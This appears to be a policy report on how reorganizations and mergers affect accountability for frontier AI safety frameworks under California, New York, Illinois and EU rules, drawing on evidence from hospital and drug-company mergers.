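| Internal rule | Management can reassign the body's work or delete the rule | The rule may not cover staff outside the division | The new owner can replace it |
| Legal duty | The company must amend the framework or break it | The duty stays with the company | The duty usually passes to the surviving company, but a sale of the model alone may leave a gap |
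| Regulator's condition | The company may need to notify the regulator first | The effect depends on whether the terms mention the division | The regulator may be able to object, if the terms cover a sale |

Whether an internal rule still applies after a reorganization can depend on its wording. Google's framework now refers to "Google" and not just to Google DeepMind, so it would still cover the responsibility team after a transfer to global affairs.

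Sixteen companies made public safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR, although some of the others may not have been building frontier models. Inflection AI, one of the original 16, had lost its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. When it made the commitments, most of the people who could have carried them out already worked elsewhere. Microsoft made the same commitments, so in this case the staff who left still worked for a company that had signed them.

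### California's SB 53

California has made it a legal duty for large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects. Two concern the company's structure: how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. The company must describe its approach to both, but it does not have to name a committee, post or person.

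A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. An internal reorganization does not trigger this or any other duty by itself. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Presumably, replacing an independent committee with a single executive would qualify and renaming the committee would not.

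Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, and the company dissolves the committee on March 1. The company can no longer follow its own framework, and California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each such violation. To avoid a penalty, the company could amend the framework the same day to let an executive decide, release a model on March 10 and publish the amendment on March 31. For the three weeks after the release, the published framework would no longer describe how the company approved models. A court might hold that the company had to follow the published version until it replaced it, but the law is unclear on this point.

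If the company's framework had used a vaguer phrase, such as Google's "appropriate governance function," the company would have had nothing to amend or justify. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to describe their governance loosely. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but vague wording is rarely false.

The law's recurring deadlines may do more to expose gaps. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also review its framework at least once a year and publish a report by the time it deploys each new frontier model. If a reorganization leaves no one responsible for one of these tasks, someone outside the company may notice. However, the quarterly duty covers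 only assessments the company has made, so a company that stopped making them might have nothing to send.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same rules on frameworks. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle a similar list of subjects, including internal governance, and the 30-day rule for material modifications is identical.

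The act also has a disclosure rule that some reorganizations will trigger. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
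- its major owners, including anyone who held 5% or more in the past five years if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held
- three contacts, the first of whom receives questions from the government

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the filed information changes materially. A merger would usually require a new statement. An internal reorganization might require one if a named contact left, but dissolving the company's safety committee would not. The contact has no duty to explain releases, and the state will not publish the contacts' details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

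New York could close much of this gap without a new law. The office that runs the system, part of the Department of Financial Services, decides what information the statement must contain and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could therefore require the statement to include who approves releases, and a change in who approves them would then count as a change to the filed information.

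Illinois passed a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modeled substantially on the other two. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that large developers must have an independent audit every year. This requirement and the duty to have a framework begin in 2028.

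The audit is the only part of the three state laws that directly examines who is in charge. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. Empowerment matters because BP's reviewers at Texas City lacked it. The auditor can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the company, and must explain any material departures from the law's requirements. The company has 30 days to publish the report with appropriate redactions.

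An annual audit could still miss a short-lived arrangement. If an auditor examined only the structure in place on one random day of the year, a structure that lasted three months would have a 25% chance of being examined. An auditor could avoid this problem by asking for every organization chart since the last audit, but the act leaves the method to the auditor.

A reorganization can also change which employees have special whistleblower protection in Illinois. The act protects "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who moves to a product team and loses those duties may no longer qualify. Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

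### Who counts as the developer after a merger

California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a person, including a company, that has trained or started training a model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The duties in these laws fall on the company rather than a division, so Google cannot avoid them by moving a team from Google DeepMind to global affairs.

Who holds a developer's obligations after a merger depends largely on how the buyer structures the deal. If the buyer purchases the developer's shares and leaves it as a subsidiary, the subsidiary is still the company that trained the model. If the buyer absorbs the developer, the surviving company generally inherits the developer's obligations under ordinary corporate law.

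A buyer that acquires only a model's weights is a harder case. Suppose North trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells the weights to South, which fine-tunes the model with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model because the laws count the original training as well as later changes. But the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power that person used for the model, and South used only

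10^24 / 10^26 = 1%

of the threshold. South might therefore not count as the model's developer, while North would count but no longer control it. This gap would matter little if South had trained a frontier model of its own, as most likely buyers have. California can also revisit the question. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definition of a frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

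Ownership also affects whether a developer counts as "large." The threshold is $500 million in revenue during the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. A small laboratory can become large when a big company buys it. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue could fall below the threshold when its parent sells it, and California would no longer require it to have a framework, even if it kept the same model and staff. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released a new frontier model.

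New York's act also lets developers argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm. A buyer could blame the laboratory it bought, and the laboratory's former owners could blame the buyer's decision to release the model. Both might be partly right, as Adams and Brooks were in the earlier example of one model under three heads.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring notice of an internal reorganization. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's section on severe risks.

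Its Measure 1.1 requires a company's framework to describe how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing these risks. Measure 1.3 requires the company to keep that description up to date and record how and why it made each change. Under Measure 1.4, the company must show the unredacted update to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, within five business days of confirming it. If a reorganization changes the allocation described in the framework, the company should therefore revise the text and notify the AI Office.

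This arrangement has two weaknesses. The five days begin only when the company has approved the update under its own procedures, and a reorganization may have left nobody to run those procedures. A company could also describe its allocation so generally that few reorganizations would make the description inaccurate.

Measure 1.3 separately requires a full assessment of the framework every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it "has been or will be materially undermined." Its examples include changes in how the company develops models, serious incidents and changes in the risks themselves. None mentions a reorganization, although one that broke up a testing team could meet the general standard.

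Measure 8.1 is more specific about structure. It divides the work into four functions:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
- managing the risks themselves
- supporting and monitoring that work
- providing assurance that it is adequate

A company can presume that it complies if, among other things, the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. This condition addresses the conflict of interest that arises when the head of an AI research division also judges its models. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for these functions, including "access to information and knowledge." Google DeepMind staff feared losing this access when they objected to the responsibility team's move.

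The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That is fewer than the 26 that Kroet (2025) reported among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Seven of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR examined have therefore signed that chapter. The other five, Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic, are not on the list.

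A company that does not sign the Code of Practice is still subject to the AI Act and must demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that from August 2, 2026, the Commission could enforce the rules by requesting information or ordering a recall.

Enforcement also depends on the AI Office having enough people to read the notices and recognize why an update about a dissolved committee matters. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of scanning developments at the frontier.

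| Rules | Start | Duty triggered by an internal reorganization | Duty triggered by a change of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None, unless the company materially modifies its framework | None by itself |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same as California; new statement if filed information changes materially | New disclosure statement if a model changes hands or filed information changes materially |
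| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Same as New York; the annual audit may also examine the new structure | Same as New York |
| EU code, safety chapter | AI Act rules from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Updated framework and notice to the AI Office if the described responsibilities change | No specific measure |

### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI has gone through two mergers while having a published framework. It combined with Elon Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX announced its acquisition of the company in February 2026.

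xAI's combination with X did not visibly change who was responsible for the framework. Four months later, xAI itself promised to sign the EU's safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). METR's December 2025 list also gives xAI as the publisher of the Risk Management Framework.

It is less certain which company has been responsible for the framework since the SpaceX deal. The Commission's list names xAI and not SpaceX, but it is undated and may not reflect the acquisition. Dated evidence confirms only that xAI was the publisher before the deal. If xAI is still a separate subsidiary, it should still be responsible for publishing the framework and paying any penalty for breaking it. If SpaceX has absorbed xAI, SpaceX should take on both responsibilities and would need to adopt xAI's framework or write its own.

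New York's law requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. This should make it clearer to outsiders which company has accepted that role. The list will not show who inside the company has the authority to stop a release.

The purchase probably did not change xAI's status as a large developer. Musk already owned both companies, so they may have counted as affiliates under common control before the purchase, in which case California would have combined their revenues.

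The content of xAI's framework may survive a merger better than most. METR observes that the framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, and a numerical limit means the same thing whoever owns the company. But the framework describes these as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize," so a new owner could stop using some of them without clearly breaking it.

### OpenAI's recapitalization

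A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, which capped investors' profits until October 28, 2025. On that date the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court, but both agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions.

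According to the statement by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation's board and can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance.

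These conditions are much more specific than anything in the state laws, because they name a body, place it outside the company's own board and give it a veto. They also settled which board OpenAI's safety framework meant. The framework gave an oversight role to a committee of "the board," but after the October 2025 recapitalization there were two boards. METR listed the same version of the framework in December, so the attorneys general had in effect clarified it without any change to its text.

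The boards are less separate than they look, because they had almost the same members when the change took effect. Kolter was the main exception. A director who has just discussed the company's revenue on one board may find it hard to ignore revenue when serving on the other.

Staff changes at OpenAI have not been a good test of the conditions. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned its members. This did not break the conditions, which protect the committee but not the teams below it. But the committee depends on employees to tell it what a model can do, so a reorganization could weaken it without changing its formal powers. A harder test would be an order from the committee to hold back a commercially important model over the chief executive's objection, or an attempt to move the committee's powers to the company's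 board.

### Naming roles and successors

Some of these problems would be smaller if frameworks named the post responsible for each decision and specified who takes over if that post is eliminated. Eliminating a named post would then force the company to amend its framework, and California's rules would require it to explain why. A successor clause would also prevent a gap in authority before the amendment. For example, it might transfer a dissolved committee's approval power to a board committee, and forbid releases if neither committee existed.

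Such a clause need not stop many releases. Suppose an approver's post is vacant 10% of the time. With a deputy whose post is also vacant 10% of the time, and independently, both would be empty only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. Reorganizations make this estimate too hopeful because they often remove an executive and a deputy together, so the successor should work in a different part of the company.

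The main objection to detailed frameworks is that they can make it harder to change a structure that needs to change. A company might keep an ineffective committee because abolishing it would require a public justification and invite criticism. Employees might keep following instructions written for an organization that no longer exists, as staff at the Texas City refinery did with Amoco's workbook on trailers. A company could also satisfy a detailed framework by keeping a committee's name while removing its experienced members.

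The objection is weaker against the state laws than against OpenAI's conditions. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time without permission, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons. That is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI has less freedom because it must notify officials before making significant changes to its governance.

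A framework can also define safety functions without prescribing an organization chart. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the EU code, allocates responsibility by function, from oversight to assurance. It also calls for lighter tests before a company gives new teams access to a model under development. A merger that opened an unreleased model to another laboratory would trigger this rule, whatever the merged division was called.

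A company could combine this approach with a dated public list of the positions that perform each function. It could then update the list on the day of a reorganization without changing the framework's main text. To make the list legally binding in California, however, the company would have to include it in the framework, and some revisions would then count as material modifications.

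## Repeated restructuring and change fatigue in health systems

Repeated reorganizations could wear out the people who perform a company's safety functions, even if the company kept a perfect list of who performs each one. Much of the research on this problem comes from health care, because hospitals and the bodies that run them reorganize often and record deaths, readmissions and complaints. However, most studies measure the effect of a single merger, and few can show whether a third reorganization in five years does more damage than the first.

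### What change fatigue is

Exhaustion is one sign of the change fatigue that repeated reorganizations can cause. *Latent profile analysis of change fatigue among clinical nurses* also lists "diminished agency" and passive acceptance of change. Researchers who study nurses use the term more broadly, for fatigue from frequent changes of any kind, including new software and new ways of organizing a shift.

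Change fatigue can be harder for managers to notice than resistance. People who resist a change argue against it or refuse to cooperate, while tired people may do neither. According to *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence*, a survey of Chinese nurses, even badly fatigued nurses may go on supporting changes, so their managers easily overlook the problem.

Overwork is also different from change fatigue, since people can have too much to do in an organization that never changes. *Job Satisfaction Mediates Associations of Change Fatigue, Organizational Support, and Work Overload*, a survey of health workers in Türkiye, measures the two separately. Hiring more people should relieve overwork but may do little for staff who are tired of restructuring. The burnout that Nolan described at Google DeepMind could be either overwork or change fatigue.

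Researchers usually measure change fatigue with six statements, such as "I'm tired of all the changes in the organization." *Analysis of the potential profile and influencing factors of nurses’ change fatigue* lists all six. Of the 650 nurses in that study, 19% fell into a high-fatigue group and 40% into a low-fatigue one. In the survey on organizational silence, the average answer was 4.23, which is only just above neutral on the usual scale of 1 to 7 described in *Identifying Change Fatigue in Nurses From Southwestern China via Latent Profile Analysis*. The survey nevertheless calls for "urgent attention."

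The statements also measure opinions about the amount of change rather than the number of changes. A nurse who dislikes the job for other reasons may agree with all six. High scores are therefore good evidence that staff feel tired of change, but weak evidence that a particular number of reorganizations caused their fatigue.

### How repetition could weaken safety

Reorganizations take up managers' attention, and managers who are reapplying for their own jobs have less time to investigate an odd test result. In February 2002 the body that inspected England's National Health Service (NHS) warned that mergers were distracting managers from the quality of care, according to the trade magazine HSJ (2002).

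A second reorganization can also break informal contacts just as a tester has learned which engineers in the new structure will answer questions honestly, and some people leave rather than rebuild them.

The most worrying effect may be that employees stay silent about problems they find, because their manager will soon be gone or the next structure will make the report irrelevant. The survey of Chinese nurses treats silence as a link between change fatigue and engagement with work. But a survey at one point in time cannot easily show which came first, and nurses who feel ignored may become both silent and tired.

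Repetition matters most if a new change arrives before people have recovered from the last one. *Change Fatigue, Job Crafting and Associated Factors Among Nurses* calls this a "saturation effect." Suppose recovery takes 18 months. An organization that restructures every three years then spends

18 / 36 = 50%

of its time recovering, and one that restructures every year never recovers. Meta reorganized its AI division several times within six months in 2025.

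A company that reorganizes often might instead learn to hand over duties properly, and its staff might learn to keep good records. But few organizations merge often enough to develop such a routine, according to a management article cited in a study of London mergers.

### Mergers of English hospitals

Naomi Fulop, a health services researcher, led that study and published its main results in the medical journal BMJ in 2002. *All pain and no gain?* (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues, 2003) gives a fuller account. The researchers examined nine mergers that took place in 1998 and 1999 between London NHS trusts, which are organizations that run hospitals or other health services in an area. They interviewed 96 people about four of the mergers, two years after those trusts had merged.

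Several people reported that the merger had set back service development by more than 18 months. In all four trusts, senior managers had at some point lost control of both strategy and daily operations, often because middle managers were appointed late. Outlying services went without proper management for months. Some patient representatives believed that certain services had neglected clinical standards during this time. In a follow-up a year later, Fulop told HSJ that some developments were two and a half years late.

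In one merger of two hospitals four miles apart, a board member said they were two decades apart in culture and practice. One hospital had widely used standard treatment protocols, but the merged trust failed to introduce them at the other. Merging AI laboratories could have the same trouble with a testing procedure that only one of them respects.

The mergers also had benefits. Previously scattered specialist mental health services gained influence, and staff in three of the trusts shared clinical practice. The mental health trust's local services suffered least, largely because the trust had finished handing their management to the boroughs before it merged.

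These interviews are good evidence of how staff experience a merger and which tasks fall behind, but weaker evidence of harm to patients, because Protopsaltis and colleagues did not compare the quality of care at merged and unmerged trusts. Senior managers gave more favorable accounts than service managers and outsiders did.

In *Can governments do it better?*, Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012) made such a comparison. Of England's 223 general hospitals in 1997, 112 merged over the next nine years, and the study covered 102 of them. Closures are unpopular, so politicians in closely contested seats had more reason to fight them. Some hospitals therefore escaped a merger for reasons unrelated to their performance, which helped make the comparison fair. The researchers matched each merging hospital with three similar ones elsewhere and followed them from two years before the merger to four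 years after.

Admissions, staff and beds each fell by about 11% to 12%, which was partly intended, because the government wanted the mergers to remove spare capacity. But admissions per employee did not rise, waiting times grew, and the average deficit reached nearly £3 million by the fourth year. The share of the budget spent on temporary staff rose by about a third, which could affect safety because temporary staff are less likely to know whom to call.

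The clinical results were mixed. More stroke patients died or returned to the hospital after discharge, and the researchers found no sign that merged hospitals were admitting sicker patients. Outcomes for heart attacks and broken hips stayed roughly the same. The stroke result might be chance, because the study tested many measures. If ten independent measures had not really changed, the chance that at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level is

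1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Jeffrey Braithwaite, an Australian health services researcher, studied restructuring within hospitals rather than mergers between them. In 2006, Braithwaite and colleagues reported that regrouping clinical departments had not made large Australian teaching hospitals more efficient. This is evidence against the promised gains, but it does not show that the changes harmed patients.

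### Acquisitions of American hospitals

The largest study found no effect on deaths. Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions*, compared 246 American hospitals that changed hands between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not. They measured how much more, or less, the acquired hospitals had changed by the third year after the deal:

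| Measure | Difference in change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | −0.03 percentage points | −0.20 to 0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | −0.10 percentage points | −0.53 to 0.34 |
| Patient experience | −0.17 standard deviations | −0.26 to −0.07 |

The result for deaths is more informative than a simple failure to find an effect. The average death rate was 6.49%, so even the upper end of the interval would be an increase of only

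0.14 / 6.49 ≈ 2%.

So a typical acquisition probably did not cause a large rise in deaths among these patients, who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

Patient experience at the acquired hospitals got worse, by about as much as a fall from the 50th to the 41st percentile. The decline continued for four years, so it does not look like a temporary disruption. It came largely from hospitals whose buyers already scored badly, and those buyers may have spread their own poor management or staffing practices. In that case, the decline would be an effect of the new owner rather than of change itself.

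Beaulieu and colleagues excluded the year of the transaction as a transition period. That was sensible for judging hospitals after the transition, but the study therefore cannot show whether they were more dangerous while duties were being reassigned. An AI company may release several models during the equivalent months of a merger or reorganization.

Other American studies found improvements after mergers. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, stroke and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. A small rural hospital that merges may gain specialists and equipment it could not afford alone.

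*Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger* describes an academic health system that fully integrated a community hospital with few resources. The death rate fell by 0.71 percentage points, or 27%, and patients reported better experiences, but deaths spiked once, immediately after the merger. The spike could be chance, though according to the study, quality often worsens briefly after a major change. This fits HSE's advice to assess the transition separately from the finished structure.

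### Stress across Danish workplaces

*Organizational Change and Employee Stress* (Dahl, 2011) used medical records rather than self-reports to study stress. It covered all prescriptions for stress-related medicine among 92,860 employees of 1,517 large Danish organizations. Employees of organizations that changed had a significantly higher risk of receiving such a prescription.

According to the American news outlet Today, the data covered 1995 to 2003, and prescriptions rose even at organizations with little change. The increase at organizations with a lot of change therefore partly reflected a general trend, but a larger share of their employees received medication. The link between change and medication was strongest where several broad changes happened at once.

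Prescription records are harder to distort than survey answers, though they miss people who never see a doctor. Fear of losing a job may explain some of the stress, in which case a reorganization without job cuts would do less harm. The study measures employees' health, so it cannot show whether stressed employees made dangerous mistakes more often.

### One merger or many

| Evidence | What it measures | Bearing on repeated change |
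|---|---|---|
| Protopsaltis and colleagues | Interviews about four London mergers | None directly; shows that recovery can take years |
| Gaynor and colleagues | Finances, waiting times and clinical outcomes | None; concerns the effect of a merger |
| Beaulieu and colleagues | Deaths, readmissions, patient experience | None; concerns the effect of an acquisition |
| Jiang and colleagues | Deaths and surgical complications | None; concerns the effect of a merger |
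| Dahl | Prescriptions for stress | Indirect; compares several changes at once with fewer |
| Surveys of change fatigue | Nurses' opinions about the amount of change | Direct, but without a count of changes or errors |

The argument that repeated reorganization is especially dangerous therefore rests on surveys of fatigue among nurses and on the long recovery times in London. It is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by following similar organizations through different numbers of reorganizations and measuring the harm to patients. Norway might be a good place to do so, since more than 90% of its public hospitals went through at least one merger between 2000 and 2010, according to *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees*.

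### The Mid Staffordshire inquiry

The best-known British case involves repeated changes among the bodies that oversee hospitals. Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in central England suffered severe neglect. Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired a public inquiry into why the oversight bodies had not stopped it, and reported in February 2013.

Constant reorganization was part of the answer. In 2006 the government merged the local bodies that paid for care, and also the regional authorities above them. Francis found that such changes had led to a loss of corporate memory and confusion about who was responsible for what. A new official might inherit a hospital's file without learning about a predecessor's worries, as happened to Brooks in the invented case of one model under three heads.

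Francis mainly blamed the hospital's board, which cut costs, ran short of nurses and failed to listen to patients. The reorganizations also covered all of England, and most hospitals did not fail in this way, so reorganization better explains why the neglect lasted so long than why it began. Francis recommended that the government publish a risk assessment and allow public debate before any major restructuring of the health system.

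### The abolition of NHS England

In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, the national body that runs the health service, and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. Streeting (2025), then health secretary, told Parliament in November that the change would happen by March 2027 if Parliament agreed.

The government is also shrinking England's 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. They have existed in law only since July 2022, and the National Audit Office called the wider systems they belong to "the latest in a long line of restructures." The boards must now cut their running costs by 43%, which means losing about 8,000 posts, or a third of their staff. By September 2026, mergers and informal groupings had reduced them to 25 boards or clusters.

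In November 2026 the National Audit Office found that the reforms had moved faster than some of the arrangements needed to support them. The government had monitored the savings closely but had less assurance that integrated care boards would keep the skills they needed. BP had a similar gap in its oversight of process safety at Texas City. Healthcare Today's *Experienced and skilled staff must be protected amid Integrated Care Board cuts* (2026) reports that local authorities said the loss of experienced staff had disrupted programs.

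Other early evidence is similar. Dunton (2026) reported in *NHS England abolition ‘is hampering £60bn New Hospital Programme’* that senior staff had quit and hiring freezes had left vacancies unfilled. Patient Safety Learning (2025) relayed complaints from primary care leaders that the boards' restructuring was distracting staff and slowing the development of community services.

The government did not fully follow Francis's advice. When asked in Parliament in December 2025 about the reorganization of integrated care boards, a health minister answered, "No formal assessment has been made," but acknowledged that the reorganization directly affected staff (Merron, 2025, *Integrated Care Boards*). The Department of Health and Social Care published *Health Bill* (2026), an assessment of the plan to abolish NHS England, in May 2026, 14 months after the plan was announced.

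There is little sign so far of harm to patients. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the health service's performance has stabilized under the current government, and the auditors found that some new boards were already making progress with local plans. But NHS England has not yet closed, and the boards do not treat patients directly. If they lose the people who know which hospitals are struggling, the effect on patients may take years to appear.

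### What an AI division would have to measure

Hospitals can detect small changes because they treat so many people. The comparison hospitals in the American acquisition study averaged 3,201 Medicare admissions a year, so a death rate of 6.49% means about 208 deaths. An AI division may release ten models a year. If a reorganization doubled the chance of a bad release from 2% to 4%, the chance of a year without one would fall only from

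0.98^10 ≈ 82% to 0.96^10 ≈ 66%.

A good year would therefore reveal very little. An AI division would need measures that change more often than its count of disasters:

| Hospital measure | Possible equivalent in an AI division | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Severe harm traced to a released model | Rare, and hard to trace |
| Readmissions | Withdrawals and emergency safeguards within 30 days of release | A company that looks harder finds more problems |
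| Patient experience | Anonymous survey of testers about their access, workload and freedom to object | Unhappy staff may rate everything badly |
| Recommended treatments given | Share of required tests finished on the final version before release | Staff can choose easier tests |
| Waiting time | Days between the last test result and the release | A long gap may mean that the results are out of date |

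The share of tests finished on time is probably the most useful measure, because a division could calculate it for every model. But Beaulieu and colleagues warn that hospitals' scores for recommended treatments can improve just because staff record the treatments differently. So a division would have to set its definitions before a reorganization and keep them afterward, even if the team responsible for the figures changed.

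Such a study would also need results from the transition, the period the acquisition study left out. To test for change fatigue, it could record how many reorganizations each tester had been through in the past two years. Researchers could then compare testers in the same company and see whether those who had been through the most reorganizations found fewer problems, or reported fewer of the ones they found.

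## What drug company mergers show about combining research organizations

A single AI division reorganizes too rarely to learn much from its own record. Drug companies have been merging whole research organizations for decades, and economists can follow the results through patents, spending and drug approvals.

Drug research resembles frontier AI research in that projects are expensive, experts are scarce, and it can take years to discover that a project has failed. About one in five drugs that enter human trials win American approval, according to *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011). Developing a new compound and getting it approved usually takes about eight years, according to Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation*.

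In 2009 Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth for $68 billion, and Merck agreed to buy Schering-Plough for $41 billion. Comanor and Scherer estimated that the two merged companies would account for as much as 51% of the American industry's research spending. AI models take months rather than years to build, so an AI company should discover a bad research decision sooner than a drug company.

### The knowledge that a merger can lose

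Research organizations rarely record why they made past decisions, such as abandoning a compound that looked promising, or which employees know what. In an AI division, a tester might remember that an old model scored low on a biology test because it refused to answer questions, not because it lacked the knowledge, and an engineer might know which tester to ask.

Ornaghi's model of drug discovery shows how losing such knowledge could reduce a company's output. In simplified form, the expected number of patents is

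P = c × R^a × Z^b,

where R is research spending, Z is the company's knowledge, and the other letters are constants. A merger could raise Z if the two staffs learn from each other. But the knowledge is in the heads of biologists and chemists, so job cuts can leave the merged company knowing less than its two parts did. After Glaxo took over Wellcome in the 1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British laboratory, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff. Several experts thought the company lost more talent than it had expected.

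Suppose that a and b are both 0.5 and a merger destroys a fifth of the knowledge. If spending stays the same, output falls by

1 − 0.8^0.5 ≈ 11%.

But each dollar now achieves less, so the company has reason to spend less. With these invented values, the most profitable level of spending also falls by 20%, and the combined effect is a 20% fall in output. Lost knowledge can therefore be one cause of a cut in research spending after a merger.

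### An insider's account from Pfizer

John LaMattina ran research and development at Pfizer for five years and left in 2007. In a 2011 article he blamed the industry's falling productivity on large mergers and the budget cuts that came with them, rather than on harder science or stricter regulation. He called their effect on research "devastating," according to Pharmafile's *Mergers and spending cuts damaging drug research*.

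LaMattina had inside knowledge of Pfizer's mergers, but he was explaining a decline that had happened partly under his own leadership, and by 2011 he worked for a venture capital firm.

Munos (2009) analyzed about 1,200 drugs approved in the United States since 1950 and found that companies' output of new drugs had stayed essentially constant. But research spending by American companies more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. Each new drug therefore cost much more, and mergers are only one possible reason. Patricia Danzon, an economist, told Knowledge at Wharton that the easy discoveries had already been made, leaving harder diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. She did not think cuts after mergers explained the fall in productivity.

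### Comparing companies that merged with companies that did not

Companies often merge because they are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of merged and unmerged companies would make the merger look like the cause of problems that came before it. *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries* (Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, 2007) examined 383 companies between 1988 and 2001. Large companies tended to merge when their patents were about to expire or they had few new drugs on the way. Small ones tended to sell when they were short of money.

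The usual remedy is propensity score matching. Researchers estimate each company's chance of merging from its finances, products and patents, then compare merged companies with independent ones that had a similar chance. Danzon and colleagues used this method, and according to Ornaghi's summary of an earlier version of their study, large merged companies and comparable independent ones had similar changes in value, sales, staff and research spending.

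Later studies found more harm. Ornaghi (2009), in *Mergers and innovation in big pharma*, studied large mergers between 1988 and 2004. The merged companies did worse on average than companies that had not merged, even when matched with similar ones. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, also matched companies and compared changes over time. They found that patenting and research spending fell substantially after European mergers between competing drug companies.

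The size of the decline is uncertain because *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi) and the review *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) give different figures for the same earlier studies.

| Result | Figure in Ornaghi and Cassi | Figure in Haucap and Stiebale |
|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi: fall in patents | 10% to 20% | More than 25% |
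| Ornaghi: fall in research spending | 5% to 10% | About 6% |
| Haucap and colleagues: fall in patents | 30% | More than 40% |
| Haucap and colleagues: fall in research spending | About 20% | Not given |

In every pair of figures, patents fell by more than spending, which fits the idea that the companies lost knowledge as well as money. But Haucap and Stiebale report that patents also fell by 25% at competitors that had not merged. Those companies had not lost any staff to a merger, so weaker competition may have given everyone less reason to invent. If the same force cut the merging companies' patents by 25%, the rest of a 40% decline would be

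1 − 0.60 / 0.75 = 20%.

Lost expertise, job cuts and canceled projects would have to account for only that part. Matching also can't adjust for problems that only a company's managers knew about. If they merged because they knew an important drug was about to fail, the matched company would not have had the same problem.

Mergers of similar laboratories did not go better than mergers of dissimilar ones. An early version of Ornaghi's study linked greater technological similarity to worse results, while the published version reports only that similarity did not help. Similar laboratories may learn more from each other, but managers can also find more duplicate jobs to cut. DeepMind and the Brain team did closely related work.

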